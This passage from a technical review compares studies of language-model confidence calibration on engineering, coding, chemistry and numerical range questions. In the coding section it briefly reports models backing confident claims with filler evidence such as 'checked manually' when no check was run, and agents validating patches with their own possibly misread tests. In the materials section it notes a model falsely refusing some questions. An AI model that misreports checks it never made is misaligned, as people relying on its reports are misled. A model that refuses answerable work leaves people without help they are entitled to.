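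Electrical engineering is therefore very probably in the formal group, which had the lowest mean AUROC. But it makes up less than 8 per cent of that group, so a random draw of 250 questions from the group would include about 19 on electrical engineering. A model that gets 85 per cent of those right makes about three errors, which is too few to estimate AUROC for engineering. The result for formal reasoning mainly reflects questions on mathematics, logic and computing.

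#### Why one model's profile can mislead

For some models, the differences between groups were much larger than the averages show. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.889 on applied questions but 0.485 on natural science, which is slightly worse than chance. An engineer might conclude that this model's confidence is a very good guide to whether its answers are right on regulations, but useless on physics.

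However, the science figure is based on only seven errors, because the run stopped early and covered only 171 science questions. The AUROC comes to 0.485 if all seven errors had the same top confidence as 159 of the 164 right answers. If the model had given just one of the seven a lower confidence than every right answer, the AUROC would have been 0.56.

Cacioli warns against interpreting such profiles for individual models. When he split each model's questions at random into two halves, the patterns across the six groups in the two halves were almost uncorrelated, with a typical correlation of 0.08. He also ran GLM-5 twice on the same 598 questions, three months apart. Its AUROC for formal reasoning rose from 0.61 to 0.76, but the model made only three formal-reasoning errors in the first run and five in the second.

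The gap between GPT-5.4's results on applied questions and formal reasoning is harder to dismiss. Its AUROC was 0.82 on applied questions (95 per cent interval 0.74 to 0.89) and 0.54 on formal reasoning (0.45 to 0.63), where it made 41 errors. But GPT-5.4 is one of 33 models, and picking out the most striking cases after seeing the results will always turn up some large gaps. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.85 on applied questions, 0.82 on science and 0.78 on formal reasoning, with intervals that overlap widely.

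The groups are also questionable. Cacioli found that subjects in the same group were no more alike than subjects in different groups. He ranked subjects individually by AUROC, with 1 as the best, using the 47 that had enough errors. The applied subjects had an average rank of 19.6, barely ahead of the science subjects at 21.1, while the formal subjects averaged 28.8. The difference between the applied subjects and the other two groups combined was not statistically significant. Grouping the same subjects differently could change how the groups rank.

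The second version corrected an error that could also affect similar tests. GPT-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model, often left out its confidence, and the software filled in 50 for 980 of its 1,500 answers. Cacioli first reported an AUROC of 0.530 for this model, but it was 0.800 on the 518 usable answers.

### From general knowledge to medicine

*Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler, September 2026), a study from Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, looked at specialisation more directly. It tested five models, ranging from Mistral's 3-billion-parameter Ministral 3 to GPT-4.1, on three sets of questions: general questions that invite common misconceptions, MMLU questions, and questions from medical entrance exams. The models answered in free text without seeing any options, and another language model marked the answers.

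The researchers then compared nine ways of calculating confidence. Most were variants of P(True), in which the model judges a proposed answer. The table shows the highest accuracy and the highest AUROC that any method reached for two of the models.

| Question set | GPT-4.1 accuracy | GPT-4.1 AUROC | Ministral 3 accuracy | Ministral 3 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 74% | 0.71 | 40% | 0.62 |
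| MMLU | 64% | 0.62 | 36% | 0.72 |
| Medical | 45% | 0.67 | 22% | 0.74 |

Accuracy fell for both models as the questions became more specialised, but AUROC did not consistently fall. The smaller model had the higher AUROC on MMLU and the medical questions, although it answered correctly about half as often as the larger one. For the other three models, the best AUROC on each set was between 0.65 and 0.74.

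The figures in the table come from the best of nine methods, chosen after seeing the results, so they look more stable than the figures an engineer would get. An engineer would have to choose a method in advance, and no method was best in every case. For GPT-4.1 on the general questions, AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.71 across the nine methods, a wider spread than the differences between question sets in the table.

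The study also had no separate set of engineering questions. Medical exams depend heavily on recall, so the results may not apply to calculations. But the results do show that accuracy can fall a lot without discrimination falling too.

Kapikiran and colleagues conclude that calibration is stable across subjects, but their measure, "calibration-AUC", is a measure of what this report calls discrimination. They did not report ECE. GPT-4.1's accuracy was about 29 percentage points lower on the medical questions than on the general ones, so its calibration must have changed unless its average confidence fell by about the same amount.

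### The same AUROC with a very different ECE

Discrimination can stay the same while calibration gets much worse. In an invented example, a model answers 100 questions in each of two subjects. In both, it gives 0.95 confidence to 80 per cent of its right answers and 60 per cent of its wrong ones, and 0.85 to all other answers.

| | Easier subject | Harder subject |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 40% |
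| Answers at 0.95 | 64 right, 12 wrong | 32 right, 36 wrong |
| Answers at 0.85 | 16 right, 8 wrong | 8 right, 24 wrong |
| Average confidence | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| ECE | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Error rate among answers at 0.95 | 16% | 53% |

The ECE values are close to those of GPT-4o mini in biology and engineering, but the model separates right answers from wrong ones equally well in both subjects. So the poor calibration that Zong and colleagues found in engineering is compatible with Kapikiran and colleagues' finding that discrimination stayed stable as questions became more specialised.

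The last row matters most to an engineer. Of the answers given at 0.95 confidence, 16 per cent are wrong in the easier subject and 53 per cent in the harder one. A confidence threshold that is safe in one field may therefore be unsafe in another, even when AUROC is stable.

Cacioli also found that discrimination can differ between subjects when accuracy is similar. This doesn't contradict the Siemens study, which compared other subjects and drew confidence from token probabilities. Results for GPT-oss-120B, which was tested in both studies, show how much such choices matter. When the model chose from four options and stated its confidence, its AUROC on MMLU questions was 0.80, although the set of answers was incomplete. With free-text answers, the best of the nine methods reached 0.65, and asking whether the answer was correct gave 0.51, about the same as chance.

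### A different result for mathematics

In 2025, Tao and colleagues compared subjects for their 80 models on MMLU-Pro and found the opposite of Cacioli's pattern, a disagreement that is harder to resolve. Average AUROC was more than 10 per cent higher on what they call reasoning subjects (mathematics, physics, biology and health) than on knowledge subjects (law, history, philosophy and psychology). Their main measure used a second model to score how certain each answer's wording sounded, but they report the same pattern for stated confidence and token probability.

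Different prompts are one possible explanation. Tao and colleagues had the models write a short analysis before answering, while Cacioli asked for the letter straight away. When a model works through a calculation, its result may match none of the options, which may lead it to lower its confidence. A model that has to pick a letter immediately has no result to compare with the options, unless it reasons internally before it replies. A written analysis may expose fewer errors on a question of law, because an incorrectly recalled rule can still lead to one of the options.

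The studies also group subjects differently. Cacioli's applied group combines law with medicine and accounting, while Tao and colleagues put law among the knowledge subjects and health among the reasoning ones. They left engineering out of both groups in this comparison, though elsewhere they describe it as a reasoning subject. Nobody has tested whether the prompt or the grouping explains the disagreement. For now, an engineer who wants a confidence figure for a calculation has some reason to ask the model for its working first, and to check the confidence figures it gives on problems with known answers.

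### What is known about newer models

GPT-4o mini is more than two years old, and later models are much better calibrated on MMLU-Pro as a whole. Tao and colleagues measured the ECE of models' stated confidence and found 0.286 for the same version of GPT-4o mini and 0.055 for DeepSeek's reasoning model, which got 85 per cent of the questions right. But engineering makes up only 8 per cent of MMLU-Pro, so even an ECE of 0.50 on the engineering questions would add at most 0.04 to the total. A model could therefore have a good overall ECE and still be very poorly calibrated on engineering.

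Engineering accuracy has also improved. The *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* reports near-expert performance from leading models in all nine of its engineering fields, but steep declines for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. If confidence stays high across subjects, large models' extra overconfidence on engineering questions should shrink as their accuracy catches up with other subjects. The small models that engineers can run on their own computers would keep much of that extra overconfidence.

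Some newer models still state nearly constant confidence, while others vary it more. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, a September 2026 audit, GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98 per cent confidence on average but answered about 82 per cent of questions correctly. Claude Fable 5 varied its confidence more. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found Claude Opus 4.6 underconfident on all four of their question types, which include multi-step arithmetic and spatial problems. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on the spatial problems, such as working out where a marble ends up when someone turns a mug with a hole in it upside down. These tasks use skills that engineers need, but neither study has an engineering category.

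No published test seems to report ECE or AUROC separately for engineering on the leading models of 2026. The 969 engineering questions in MMLU-Pro would be enough for a first test, because a model that gets 85 per cent of them right would still make about 145 errors. Researchers could use *SuperGPQA* (2025), which covers 285 graduate disciplines, to test fields such as civil, mechanical and electrical engineering separately.

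Such a test should also compare engineering questions with equally difficult questions from other subjects. Researchers could select physics or economics questions that a model gets right as often as the engineering ones, then use the same prompt to ask for its confidence on both sets. If the model's confidence were still higher on the engineering questions, that would be evidence of a problem specific to engineering.

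## Software development questions and generated code

Software developers ask language models factual questions, such as which setting makes Git detect capitalization changes in file names, and also have them write code. A factual answer is right if it matches a reference answer, but a program is right only if it does what the task requires on every input, including untested ones. Researchers have therefore tested confidence on the two tasks separately.

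### Factual questions about development

In *From Conversation to Evaluation*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) built a question set, SimpleDevQA, from real conversations with ChatGPT. In their sample of conversations about software, 39.6 per cent asked for knowledge and 32.3 per cent asked for code. Only about a quarter of the knowledge requests concerned a specific piece of code. The rest covered subjects such as databases and system design.

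The question set began with 3,000 conversations, each paired with ten web pages on the same subject. GPT-4o wrote three short questions with answers from each conversation and its pages. GPT-4o-mini removed questions that were ambiguous, too simple or impossible to verify. It also used web search to flag wrong answers for people to correct. Four strong models of the time, including GPT-4o, then tried the remaining 6,020 questions. Questions that all four answered correctly counted as easy, and the rest as difficult. A human review removed 491 of the difficult questions and none of the easy ones, leaving 2,740 difficult and 2,789 easy questions in English, Chinese and Russian.

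Zhang and colleagues tested 21 models, most of them from 2024 or early 2025, on the difficult questions. OpenAI's o3-mini did best, answering 71.8 per cent correctly, followed by DeepSeek-R1 with 67.9 per cent. The small CodeLlama-7B scored 38.9 per cent.

The study also asked models to give a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. For every model tested this way, answers with higher confidence were right more often, but accuracy stayed well below the stated confidence. The paper shows the curves only as a chart, without ECE or AUROC. It reports that relying on more confident answers can raise accuracy by 11.3 per cent on average, but gives no confidence threshold. The same figure appears as the average gain from giving models web pages to read, so one of the two may be a copying error.

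The way they selected the questions probably exaggerates the overconfidence. The version of the paper that describes the confidence test used only the difficult questions, from which the filter had removed everything that four strong models all got right. GPT-4o answered 61.9 per cent of the difficult questions correctly. It had also answered every easy question correctly during the filtering, so its accuracy on the full set would be about

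$$\frac{2{,}789 + 0.619 \times 2{,}740}{5{,}529} \approx 0.81.$$

If GPT-4o stated 80 per cent confidence throughout, it would be well calibrated on the full set but overconfident by 18 percentage points on the difficult questions. GPT-4o-mini marked the answers, and its marks matched those of human markers 91 per cent of the time. This marking is too imprecise to show whether answers given with 95 per cent confidence are correct 95 per cent of the time.

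The questions also leave out much of what developers ask. Zhang and colleagues checked 1,000 real requests for knowledge and found only 17 per cent suitable for a test with one stable, verifiable answer. Some questions have several good answers, such as how to stop colleagues from editing the same file, and others have an answer that changes, such as a library's current version. A developer can use stated confidence to decide which facts to look up first, but this test doesn't show how well this works on either kind of question.

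### Likely tokens and working programs

When a model writes code, it assigns a probability to each token, but whether the program works depends on all the tokens together. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) shows two programs that CodeLlama wrote for the same task, with similar average token probabilities. One compares every pair of elements in a list and passes the tests, while the other compares only adjacent elements and fails.

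Suppose a model is asked to write a function that checks whether any two numbers in a list are less than 0.5 apart. For the list 1.0, 5.0, 1.2, the function should return true, because 1.0 and 1.2 are 0.2 apart. A function that compares only adjacent elements returns false, because it never compares 1.0 with 1.2. Loops over adjacent elements are common in Python, so once the model has started one, every further token is a natural continuation. The mistake is in the choice of loop, which may take only a few tokens.

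Averaging over the whole program hides a few low-probability tokens. If the probability of one token in a 100-token program drops from 0.96 to 0.30, the average falls by less than 0.007. Rathnasuriya and Yang often found differences about that small between working and failing programs.

The study covered four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of Python tasks. Automatic tests determined whether each program worked. HumanEval+ has 164 short functions, MBPP+ has 378 introductory tasks, and BigCodeBench has 1,140 tasks that draw on 139 software libraries. The table shows the average token probability in programs that passed and in programs that failed.

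| Model | HumanEval+ (passed / failed) | MBPP+ (passed / failed) | BigCodeBench (passed / failed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 0.962 / 0.956 | 0.925 / 0.919 | 0.943 / 0.956 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 0.951 / 0.943 | 0.944 / 0.938 | 0.913 / 0.909 |
| OpenCoder | 0.956 / 0.948 | 0.924 / 0.922 | 0.936 / 0.934 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.947 / 0.935 | 0.901 / 0.881 | 0.897 / 0.920 |

On BigCodeBench, CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder had higher token probabilities in programs that failed than in programs that worked. Looking only at the least likely tenth of tokens didn't help. For CodeLlama, the average probability of those tokens was 0.60 in working programs and 0.73 in failing ones.

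Faulty reasoning may not be the only cause of this reversal. Qwen2.5-Coder performed about as well as DeepSeek-Coder on the two easier sets, but on BigCodeBench it passed only 8.2 per cent of the tasks, while DeepSeek-Coder passed 20.6 per cent. Some of Qwen2.5-Coder's programs may have failed for a simpler reason, such as output in the wrong format, which a model can produce with very high token probabilities. Rathnasuriya and Yang don't break down the failures by cause.

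Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, give another example of a model assigning a higher probability to a wrong program than to a correct one. The task was to add up the odd numbers in the even positions of a list, and CodeLlama 7B gave the higher probability to a program that looked in the odd positions. Its stated confidence didn't favour the correct program either. The researchers got better results from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing its output. Using these to choose among several programs raised the share of HumanEval tasks solved by an average of 21.3 per cent over a single attempt, without running any tests. Customers of a commercial model can't use this method because they don't have access to the activations.

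### Using confidence to find failing programs

Rathnasuriya and Yang also tried 17 measures of confidence taken during generation, including token probabilities, similarity between repeated samples, and another model's estimate of whether the program would pass. For each model on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, the best measure had an AUROC between 0.598 and 0.696. They left BigCodeBench out of this comparison because some models passed too few of its tasks.

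These figures somewhat overstate how well the measures work because, as in Kapikiran and colleagues' study, each comes from the best of many measures, and an AUROC from 164 tasks has a standard error of about 0.05. The best measure also varied from case to case. The one that worked best for Qwen2.5-Coder on HumanEval+ had an AUROC of 0.681 there but only 0.546 on MBPP+.

#### Keeping only the most confident programs

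On MBPP+, filtering by average token probability raised the pass rates of some models. CodeLlama passed 46 per cent of all tasks and 66 per cent of the tenth with the highest confidence. Qwen2.5-Coder passed 66 per cent of all tasks and 80 per cent of the most confident quarter. Filtering did not help OpenCoder, the most accurate of the four models, which passed 71 per cent of all tasks, 71 per cent of the most confident tenth and 67 per cent of the most confident quarter.

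On BigCodeBench, a developer who accepted only the code in which CodeLlama or Qwen2.5-Coder was most confident would have done worse than by choosing at random. None of the 285 programs in CodeLlama's most confident quarter passed, whereas a random selection of 285 would have included about 19 that did. Qwen2.5-Coder's most confident tenth also contained no working programs.

#### Recalibrating the confidence

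Recalibration made the probabilities much more realistic without making them much more useful. Rathnasuriya and Yang fitted each correction on four fifths of the programs and tested it on the rest, rotating until they had tested every program. They then compared the Brier score with the score from stating the average pass rate $r$ every time:

$$\text{skill} = 1-\frac{\text{Brier score}}{r(1-r)}.$$

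A skill of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than quoting the pass rate.

For CodeLlama on BigCodeBench, Platt scaling reduced the Brier score of the average token probability from 0.856 to 0.061. But only 6.6 per cent of the programs passed, so giving every program a 6.6 per cent chance of passing would also have scored about 0.061. The skill score, which measures improvement over that constant estimate, was only 0.001. Recalibration lowered the confidence from about 95 per cent to close to 7 per cent for nearly every program. The new scores correctly reflect how rarely the model's programs pass, but they don't identify the few that work.

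The results on MBPP+ were similar. CodeLlama's Brier score fell from 0.459 to 0.248, and its skill score was again about 0.001. The highest skill score for any model on either set was 0.041, which means its squared error was only 4 per cent lower than it would have been using the overall pass rate as the confidence for every answer.

#### Letting the model abstain

Rathnasuriya and Yang also told the models to answer only if they were more than 95 per cent confident and otherwise to write "I don't know". The prompt set a high penalty for mistakes and none for abstaining. In their main example, the task was to check whether a number is the difference of two squares, but OpenCoder wrote a program that checked for the sum.

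They report the same tendency in the other models, but they don't say how often each one abstained. The result may not apply to other models or tasks. For example, GPT-5 mini declined to answer most of the obscure factual questions in Zong and colleagues' test once it was allowed to.

Generating more programs also has limits. CodeLlama produced no working program for about 90 of the 378 MBPP+ tasks after 50 attempts at each, and the two best models produced none for 45 to 50 of them. When an attempt did work, a developer would still have needed a way to identify it.

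### Newer coding models

These figures can't serve as error rates for today's coding tools. The four models date from 2023 and 2024 and wrote each short program in one go. A current coding agent can read a whole project, run commands and revise its work. Many commercial models don't return token probabilities, and a confidence threshold that works for one model may fail for its successor. For example, instruction tuning raised OpenCoder's average token probability in failing MBPP+ programs from 0.87 to 0.92, but didn't clearly improve how well its confidence separated failing programs from working ones.

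*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which require changes to real software projects. A model wrote a patch (a set of changes to the code), and a second copy of the model estimated the chance that the patch was correct. Another copy made its estimate before the patch was written, using the task and the original code.

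| Model | Patches that worked | Average confidence after seeing the patch | AUROC after | AUROC before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three models were severely overconfident, and seeing the patch didn't help them tell successes from failures. The small differences between the last two columns could be due to chance. One explanation is that a plausible patch makes the task look easier than it is.

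Asking the reviewing copy to look for bugs reduced ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. For the GPT model, the new prompt lowered confidence about equally for working and failing patches. With the original prompt, Platt scaling reduced the GPT model's ECE to 0.01, but the AUROC was 0.58, so the scaled scores would do little to help a developer choose between patches. The reviewing models in this study could read the code but not run it.

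Confidence clearly separated good patches from bad ones in another set of tasks, perhaps because these tasks varied more in difficulty. *EET* (2026) uses a model's confidence in a patch to decide when an agent should stop working. In tests with GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 on SWE-bench Verified, patches with confidence above 90 passed 63.6 to 92.6 per cent of the time, depending on the model and agent software. Patches below 40 passed 8.7 to 13.8 per cent of the time. But if a developer had accepted every patch above 90, 7 to 36 per cent of them would have been faulty.

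Agreement between runs can also mislead. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) ran each coding agent five times on every task and found cases where an agent returned the same wrong patch every time.

Confidence in a patch may be more accurate if the model gives it for one requirement at a time. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, Bui (2026) found that four Gemini Flash models, from 3.5 Flash-Lite to 3.8 Flash, gave unreliable confidence in a whole patch, but their confidence in a specific requirement had a much lower Brier score. If a patch has ten independent requirements, each with a 95 per cent chance of being met, the chance that all ten are met is only $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$.

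Bui also found that confidence was a good guide when it was based on a concrete check, such as a passing test, but could be wrong when the agent had not yet run any tests. On closed-book exam questions, where the models had no tools, asking for evidence often produced filler such as "checked manually".

### Running tests

Developers can often check an answer by running it, in seconds and at little cost. A hydraulic engineer can't build a dam to find out whether the model was right. How much a passing test should raise confidence depends on how many wrong programs would also pass it. If a share $q$ of programs are right, all the right ones pass, and a share $m$ of the wrong ones pass too, then

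$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{passes}) = \frac{q}{q+(1-q)m}.$$

Suppose half of a model's programs are right and all of those pass the tests. If 20 per cent of the wrong ones also pass, a program that passes has an 83 per cent chance of being right. That chance falls to 56 per cent if 80 per cent of the wrong ones pass.

Tests can miss the error in the routine that compares only adjacent elements. The two closest numbers in a sorted list are always next to each other, so the routine is correct for every sorted list. A developer could test it on a thousand sorted lists without finding the error, but the unsorted list 1.0, 5.0, 1.2 would expose it.

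Reliable test results can make a reviewing model far more accurate. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave six models a benchmark's official test results and asked them to judge 122 patches by coding agents. With these results, five of the six caught more faulty patches and rejected fewer good ones, and two judged every patch correctly. Official tests aren't available for new work, and the researchers say equally reliable checks are the main thing still missing. When they gave reviewing models structured evidence that nobody had checked, the models caught more faults but also rejected more good patches.

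The agent often chooses its own tests. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined 893 runs in which the open model Qwen3.6-27B had passed a test of its choice, and checked the patches against hidden tests. In 52 per cent of the runs, the agent had tested the module or file that holds the hidden tests, yet 28 per cent of those patches failed the hidden tests. When it had run other tests from the project, or only a script of its own, 40 per cent failed. An agent that misreads a task can write the same misreading into its test. For example, OpenCoder's program for the difference of two squares could have passed if the model had tested it with examples of sums.

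Ordinary tests can also miss security flaws, because they check whether a program does its job, not whether someone can misuse it. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026) used both functional tests and simulated attacks to check 36,000 programs that GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the newer Qwen3-Coder-Next wrote for 100 security-critical tasks. All three models were often overconfident, and their confidence that a program worked was even less well calibrated than their confidence that it was secure.

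A login page that accepts the right password and rejects a wrong one passes an ordinary test, even if an attacker can get in by typing a database command into the name field. The developer has to test for that attack to find the flaw.

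## Chemistry and materials questions, and numerical estimates

Reliable confidence would be especially useful in chemistry because some answers are more dangerous to test than code is. If a model wrongly says that two chemicals are safe together, mixing them to check could hurt someone. Many answers in chemistry and materials science are quantities, such as the strength of an alloy, and for these an engineer needs a range of likely values.

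### Confidence on chemistry questions

*A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities* (Mirza, Alampara and colleagues, May 2025) presents ChemBench, a set of 2,788 chemistry questions, 2,544 of them multiple choice. The models it tested date from 2024 or earlier. On a subset of 236 questions, OpenAI's o1-preview answered almost twice as many correctly as the best of the 19 chemists who took part.

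The researchers gave some of the best models each question, with any answer options, and asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that they could answer correctly. The models gave these ratings without seeing their own answers, unlike in the hydraulics test, where the prompt displayed the answer it asked about.

Mirza and colleagues count a model as well calibrated if its share of correct answers rises with each confidence score. This standard depends on the order of the scores, so it is closer to discrimination than to calibration, and it doesn't require converting a 4 into a percentage. Most of the models failed it. For some, the scores had no meaningful relation to whether the answers were correct. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores seemed better on average.

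#### Safety questions

GPT-4 correctly answered one of seven questions about the safety of particular compounds. It rated its confidence in that answer 1, the lowest possible score, and its confidence in the six wrong answers averaged 4. Someone who trusted these scores would have discarded the only right answer. But seven questions are too few to show how often this happens. A single score of 1 placed at random would land on the right answer one time in seven.

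Claude 3.5 Sonnet's confidence scores were also misleading on questions about hazard pictograms, the warning symbols on chemical labels. They averaged 2.0 for right answers and 1.83 for wrong ones, a difference too small to show which answers to check. Because both averages are low, at least two thirds of the answers must have scored below 4, and an engineer who looked up every answer below 4 would have checked most of them. That makes these scores less dangerous than GPT-4's high scores on wrong answers.

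A model can pass an exam despite this weakness. GPT-4 correctly answered 71 per cent of a sample of questions from a German certification exam on hazardous chemicals, enough to pass, although models did poorly on chemical safety overall. Mirza and colleagues found that a system that searches research papers did not solve the problem of missing facts, probably because those facts are in specialised databases such as PubChem. An engineer who needs to know a compound's hazards should also check such a database, however confident the model is.

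#### Newer models

Models have since become more accurate on chemistry. *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (Runcie, Deane and Imrie, 2025) introduced 816 short-answer questions about molecules. Three reasoning models from 2025, o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, got 50 to 57 per cent right, compared with 3 to 7 per cent for models without reasoning. Higher accuracy alone doesn't show that the models' confidence became more useful.

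Some evidence comes from a related task, marking chemistry answers. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026), the open model Qwen3-80B marked 77.5 per cent of answers correctly in its reasoning version and 71.7 per cent in its standard version. Reasoning also reduced ECE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 0.197 to 0.142. But on the Brier score, where lower is better, both versions did worse than if they had always stated their average accuracy as their confidence. The reasoning version scored 0.187 instead of 0.174, and the standard version scored 0.240 instead of 0.203.

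### Lower ECE with confident errors

In *CARAT*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a newer model, Qwen3.6-27B, to answer questions about crystal structures, using 65,536 examples, and tested it on 1,024 questions about other materials. They mainly studied whether the model reasons from a crystal's structure or copies an answer already printed in the description. In an appendix, they also report lower ECE but still high confidence on wrong answers, though the text gives no figures for either.

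Both can be true because ECE is an average over all answers, and wrong answers may be a small share of them. Let $A$ be the accuracy, $c_R$ the average confidence in right answers and $c_W$ the average confidence in wrong ones. The calibration gap, average confidence minus accuracy, is then

$$G = (1-A)\,c_W - A\,(1-c_R).$$

The confidence in wrong answers counts toward ECE only in proportion to their share, $1-A$. If a model always states a confidence of 0.95 and gets 60 of 100 questions right, its ECE is 0.35. If training raises that to 92, its ECE falls to 0.03, but the eight remaining errors still have a confidence of 0.95. An engineer would see fewer wrong answers after training, but could not use the confidence to find them.

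The lower ECE in CARAT could come from higher accuracy, or from lower confidence on every answer, as in the telecommunications tests.

Questions that contain their own answers can also make ECE look good. When the description stated a crystal's symmetry group, the trained model answered every symmetry question correctly. A version trained and tested on descriptions without the symmetry information got 71.2 per cent right. Confidence of 99 per cent would be almost perfectly calibrated in the first case and too high by about 28 percentage points in the second. The second case applies to an engineer trying to work out the symmetry of a new crystal, because the description would not yet include it.

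Wu and colleagues also trained the model to decline questions that lacked the necessary evidence. It then made no errors on the questions it answered, but a false refusal rate of 4.26 per cent lowered its overall accuracy.

### Ranges and their coverage

A model that predicts an alloy's strength as 412 megapascals (MPa) will almost never be exactly right, so its confidence in that figure means little. It is more useful to ask the model for a range, such as 390 to 435 MPa, that has, say, a 90 per cent chance of containing the true value.

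The coverage of such ranges is the share that contain the true value. The range for quantity $i$, from $L_i$ to $U_i$, contains the true value $y_i$ if $L_i \le y_i \le U_i$. If $m$ of the $N$ ranges do so, the coverage is $m/N$.

If a model's 90 per cent ranges are calibrated, about 90 in 100 contain the true value. If fewer do, the model is overconfident.

A fair test has to penalise wide ranges as well as measure coverage, because coverage alone is easy to achieve. A range from zero to infinity contains every possible strength but is no use to a designer. A model could reach exactly 90 per cent coverage by giving that range nine times out of ten and an impossible value the tenth time.

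### FermiEval

In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) built a test called FermiEval from questions set for the Science Olympiad, a school competition. The questions call for rough estimates, such as how many feet of label it would take to wrap enough soup cans to fill an Olympic pool. Answers are given as powers of ten, so the answer to that question, about two million feet, counts as $10^6$.

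Epstein and colleagues tested small commercial models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, on 500 questions, asking for ranges at several confidence levels. On average, ranges meant to have a 99 per cent chance of containing the answer did so about 65 per cent of the time.

Requesting a higher confidence level barely changed the result. The table shows GPT-4o mini's coverage for the ranges it wrote and for ranges that the researchers built from its token probabilities. They built each range by adding powers of ten, starting with the most probable, until the combined probability passed the requested level.

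| Requested level | Coverage, written ranges | Coverage, token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

If an engineer asks this model for a 99 per cent range to be safe, that range is about as likely to contain the true value as the model's 90 per cent range.

#### How the score works

FermiEval scores each range with a rule called the Winkler score:

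$$S = (U-L) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\,d.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the permitted share of misses (0.01 for a 99 per cent range), and $d$ is the distance from the true value to the nearer end of the range, or zero if the range contains the true value. $L$, $U$ and $d$ are all in powers of ten. Lower scores are better.

Suppose a model gives $10^7$ to $10^8$ feet as its 99 per cent range for the soup-can labels. The range is one power of ten wide and misses the right answer by one power of ten, so

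$$S = 1 + \frac{2}{0.01}\times 1 = 201.$$

If the model had given a range of $10^6$ to $10^8$, its score would have been 2. Widening the range by one power of ten would have added 1 point and removed 200.

The penalty for a miss also sets the best width. Lowering the bottom of a range slightly always adds that amount to the score, but reduces the score by $2/\alpha$ times that amount if the true value lies below the range. The addition and the expected reduction are equal when the chance of a value below the range is $\alpha/2$, or 0.5 per cent for a 99 per cent range. The same is true at the top. A model therefore gets its best expected score by giving the range to which it actually assigns 99 per cent probability, not a narrower or wider one.

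At the 99 per cent level, the models scored between 238 and 322. By this measure, their ranges were worse than always answering "between $10^{-100}$ and $10^{100}$", an uninformative range that would have scored 200 because it contains every answer in the set. GPT-4o mini scored 238 with 64 per cent coverage, which implies that its misses were about three powers of ten outside the range on average, though a few extreme misses could account for much of that.

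Some of the misses may be due to errors in the answer key. One question is how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania, and the key gives $10^{13}$. A penny is 19 millimetres across and the state covers about 119,000 square kilometres, so the answer is closer to $4\times10^{14}$. A model that correctly answered $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ would count as wrong.

#### A possible explanation

Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model's ranges reflect only part of the distribution of answers that its knowledge allows. If they reflect a share $\beta$ of the full distribution each time, ranges with a stated confidence of $1-\alpha$ will cover only $\beta(1-\alpha)$ of it. With $\beta = 0.65$, 90 per cent ranges would cover about 59 per cent and 99 per cent ranges about 64 per cent, close to GPT-4o mini's results.

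If different runs do consider different parts of the distribution, an engineer could remedy the problem by asking for the range many times and combining one of the lowest lower ends with one of the highest upper ends. The researchers prove that this would work under their assumptions, but they report no test of it. It would not help if the model's knowledge were wrong.

### Ranges from newer models

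Larger and newer models also give ranges that are too narrow. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked eleven models for 95 per cent ranges on population statistics, such as the share of Germans who are extremely conscientious. Coverage, the share of ranges that contained the true value, was between 9 and 44 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 42.6 per cent and GPT-5.2 averaged 20.0 per cent. More reasoning made the ranges wider but didn't consistently improve their coverage.

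In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) found better results on 1,000 forecasts of quantities in the news, for which models could search earlier articles. The best of eleven models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 79.1 per cent coverage with 90 per cent ranges, and the worst reached 61.5 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 65 to 73 per cent, depending on its reasoning setting. This was far above its result on population statistics, even though it was asked for a lower level of confidence here. Coverage therefore depends heavily on the questions, so an engineer has to measure it on the quantities that matter for the job.

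Most models' ranges were also less reliable for large numbers, covering more than 80 per cent of values between 1 and 10 but less than 65 per cent of values above 100,000. Qin and Andriushchenko did not test whether a change of units, such as asking for pascals instead of megapascals, would have the same effect. All the models did give wider ranges when their estimates were further off, so the width gave some indication of the likely error.

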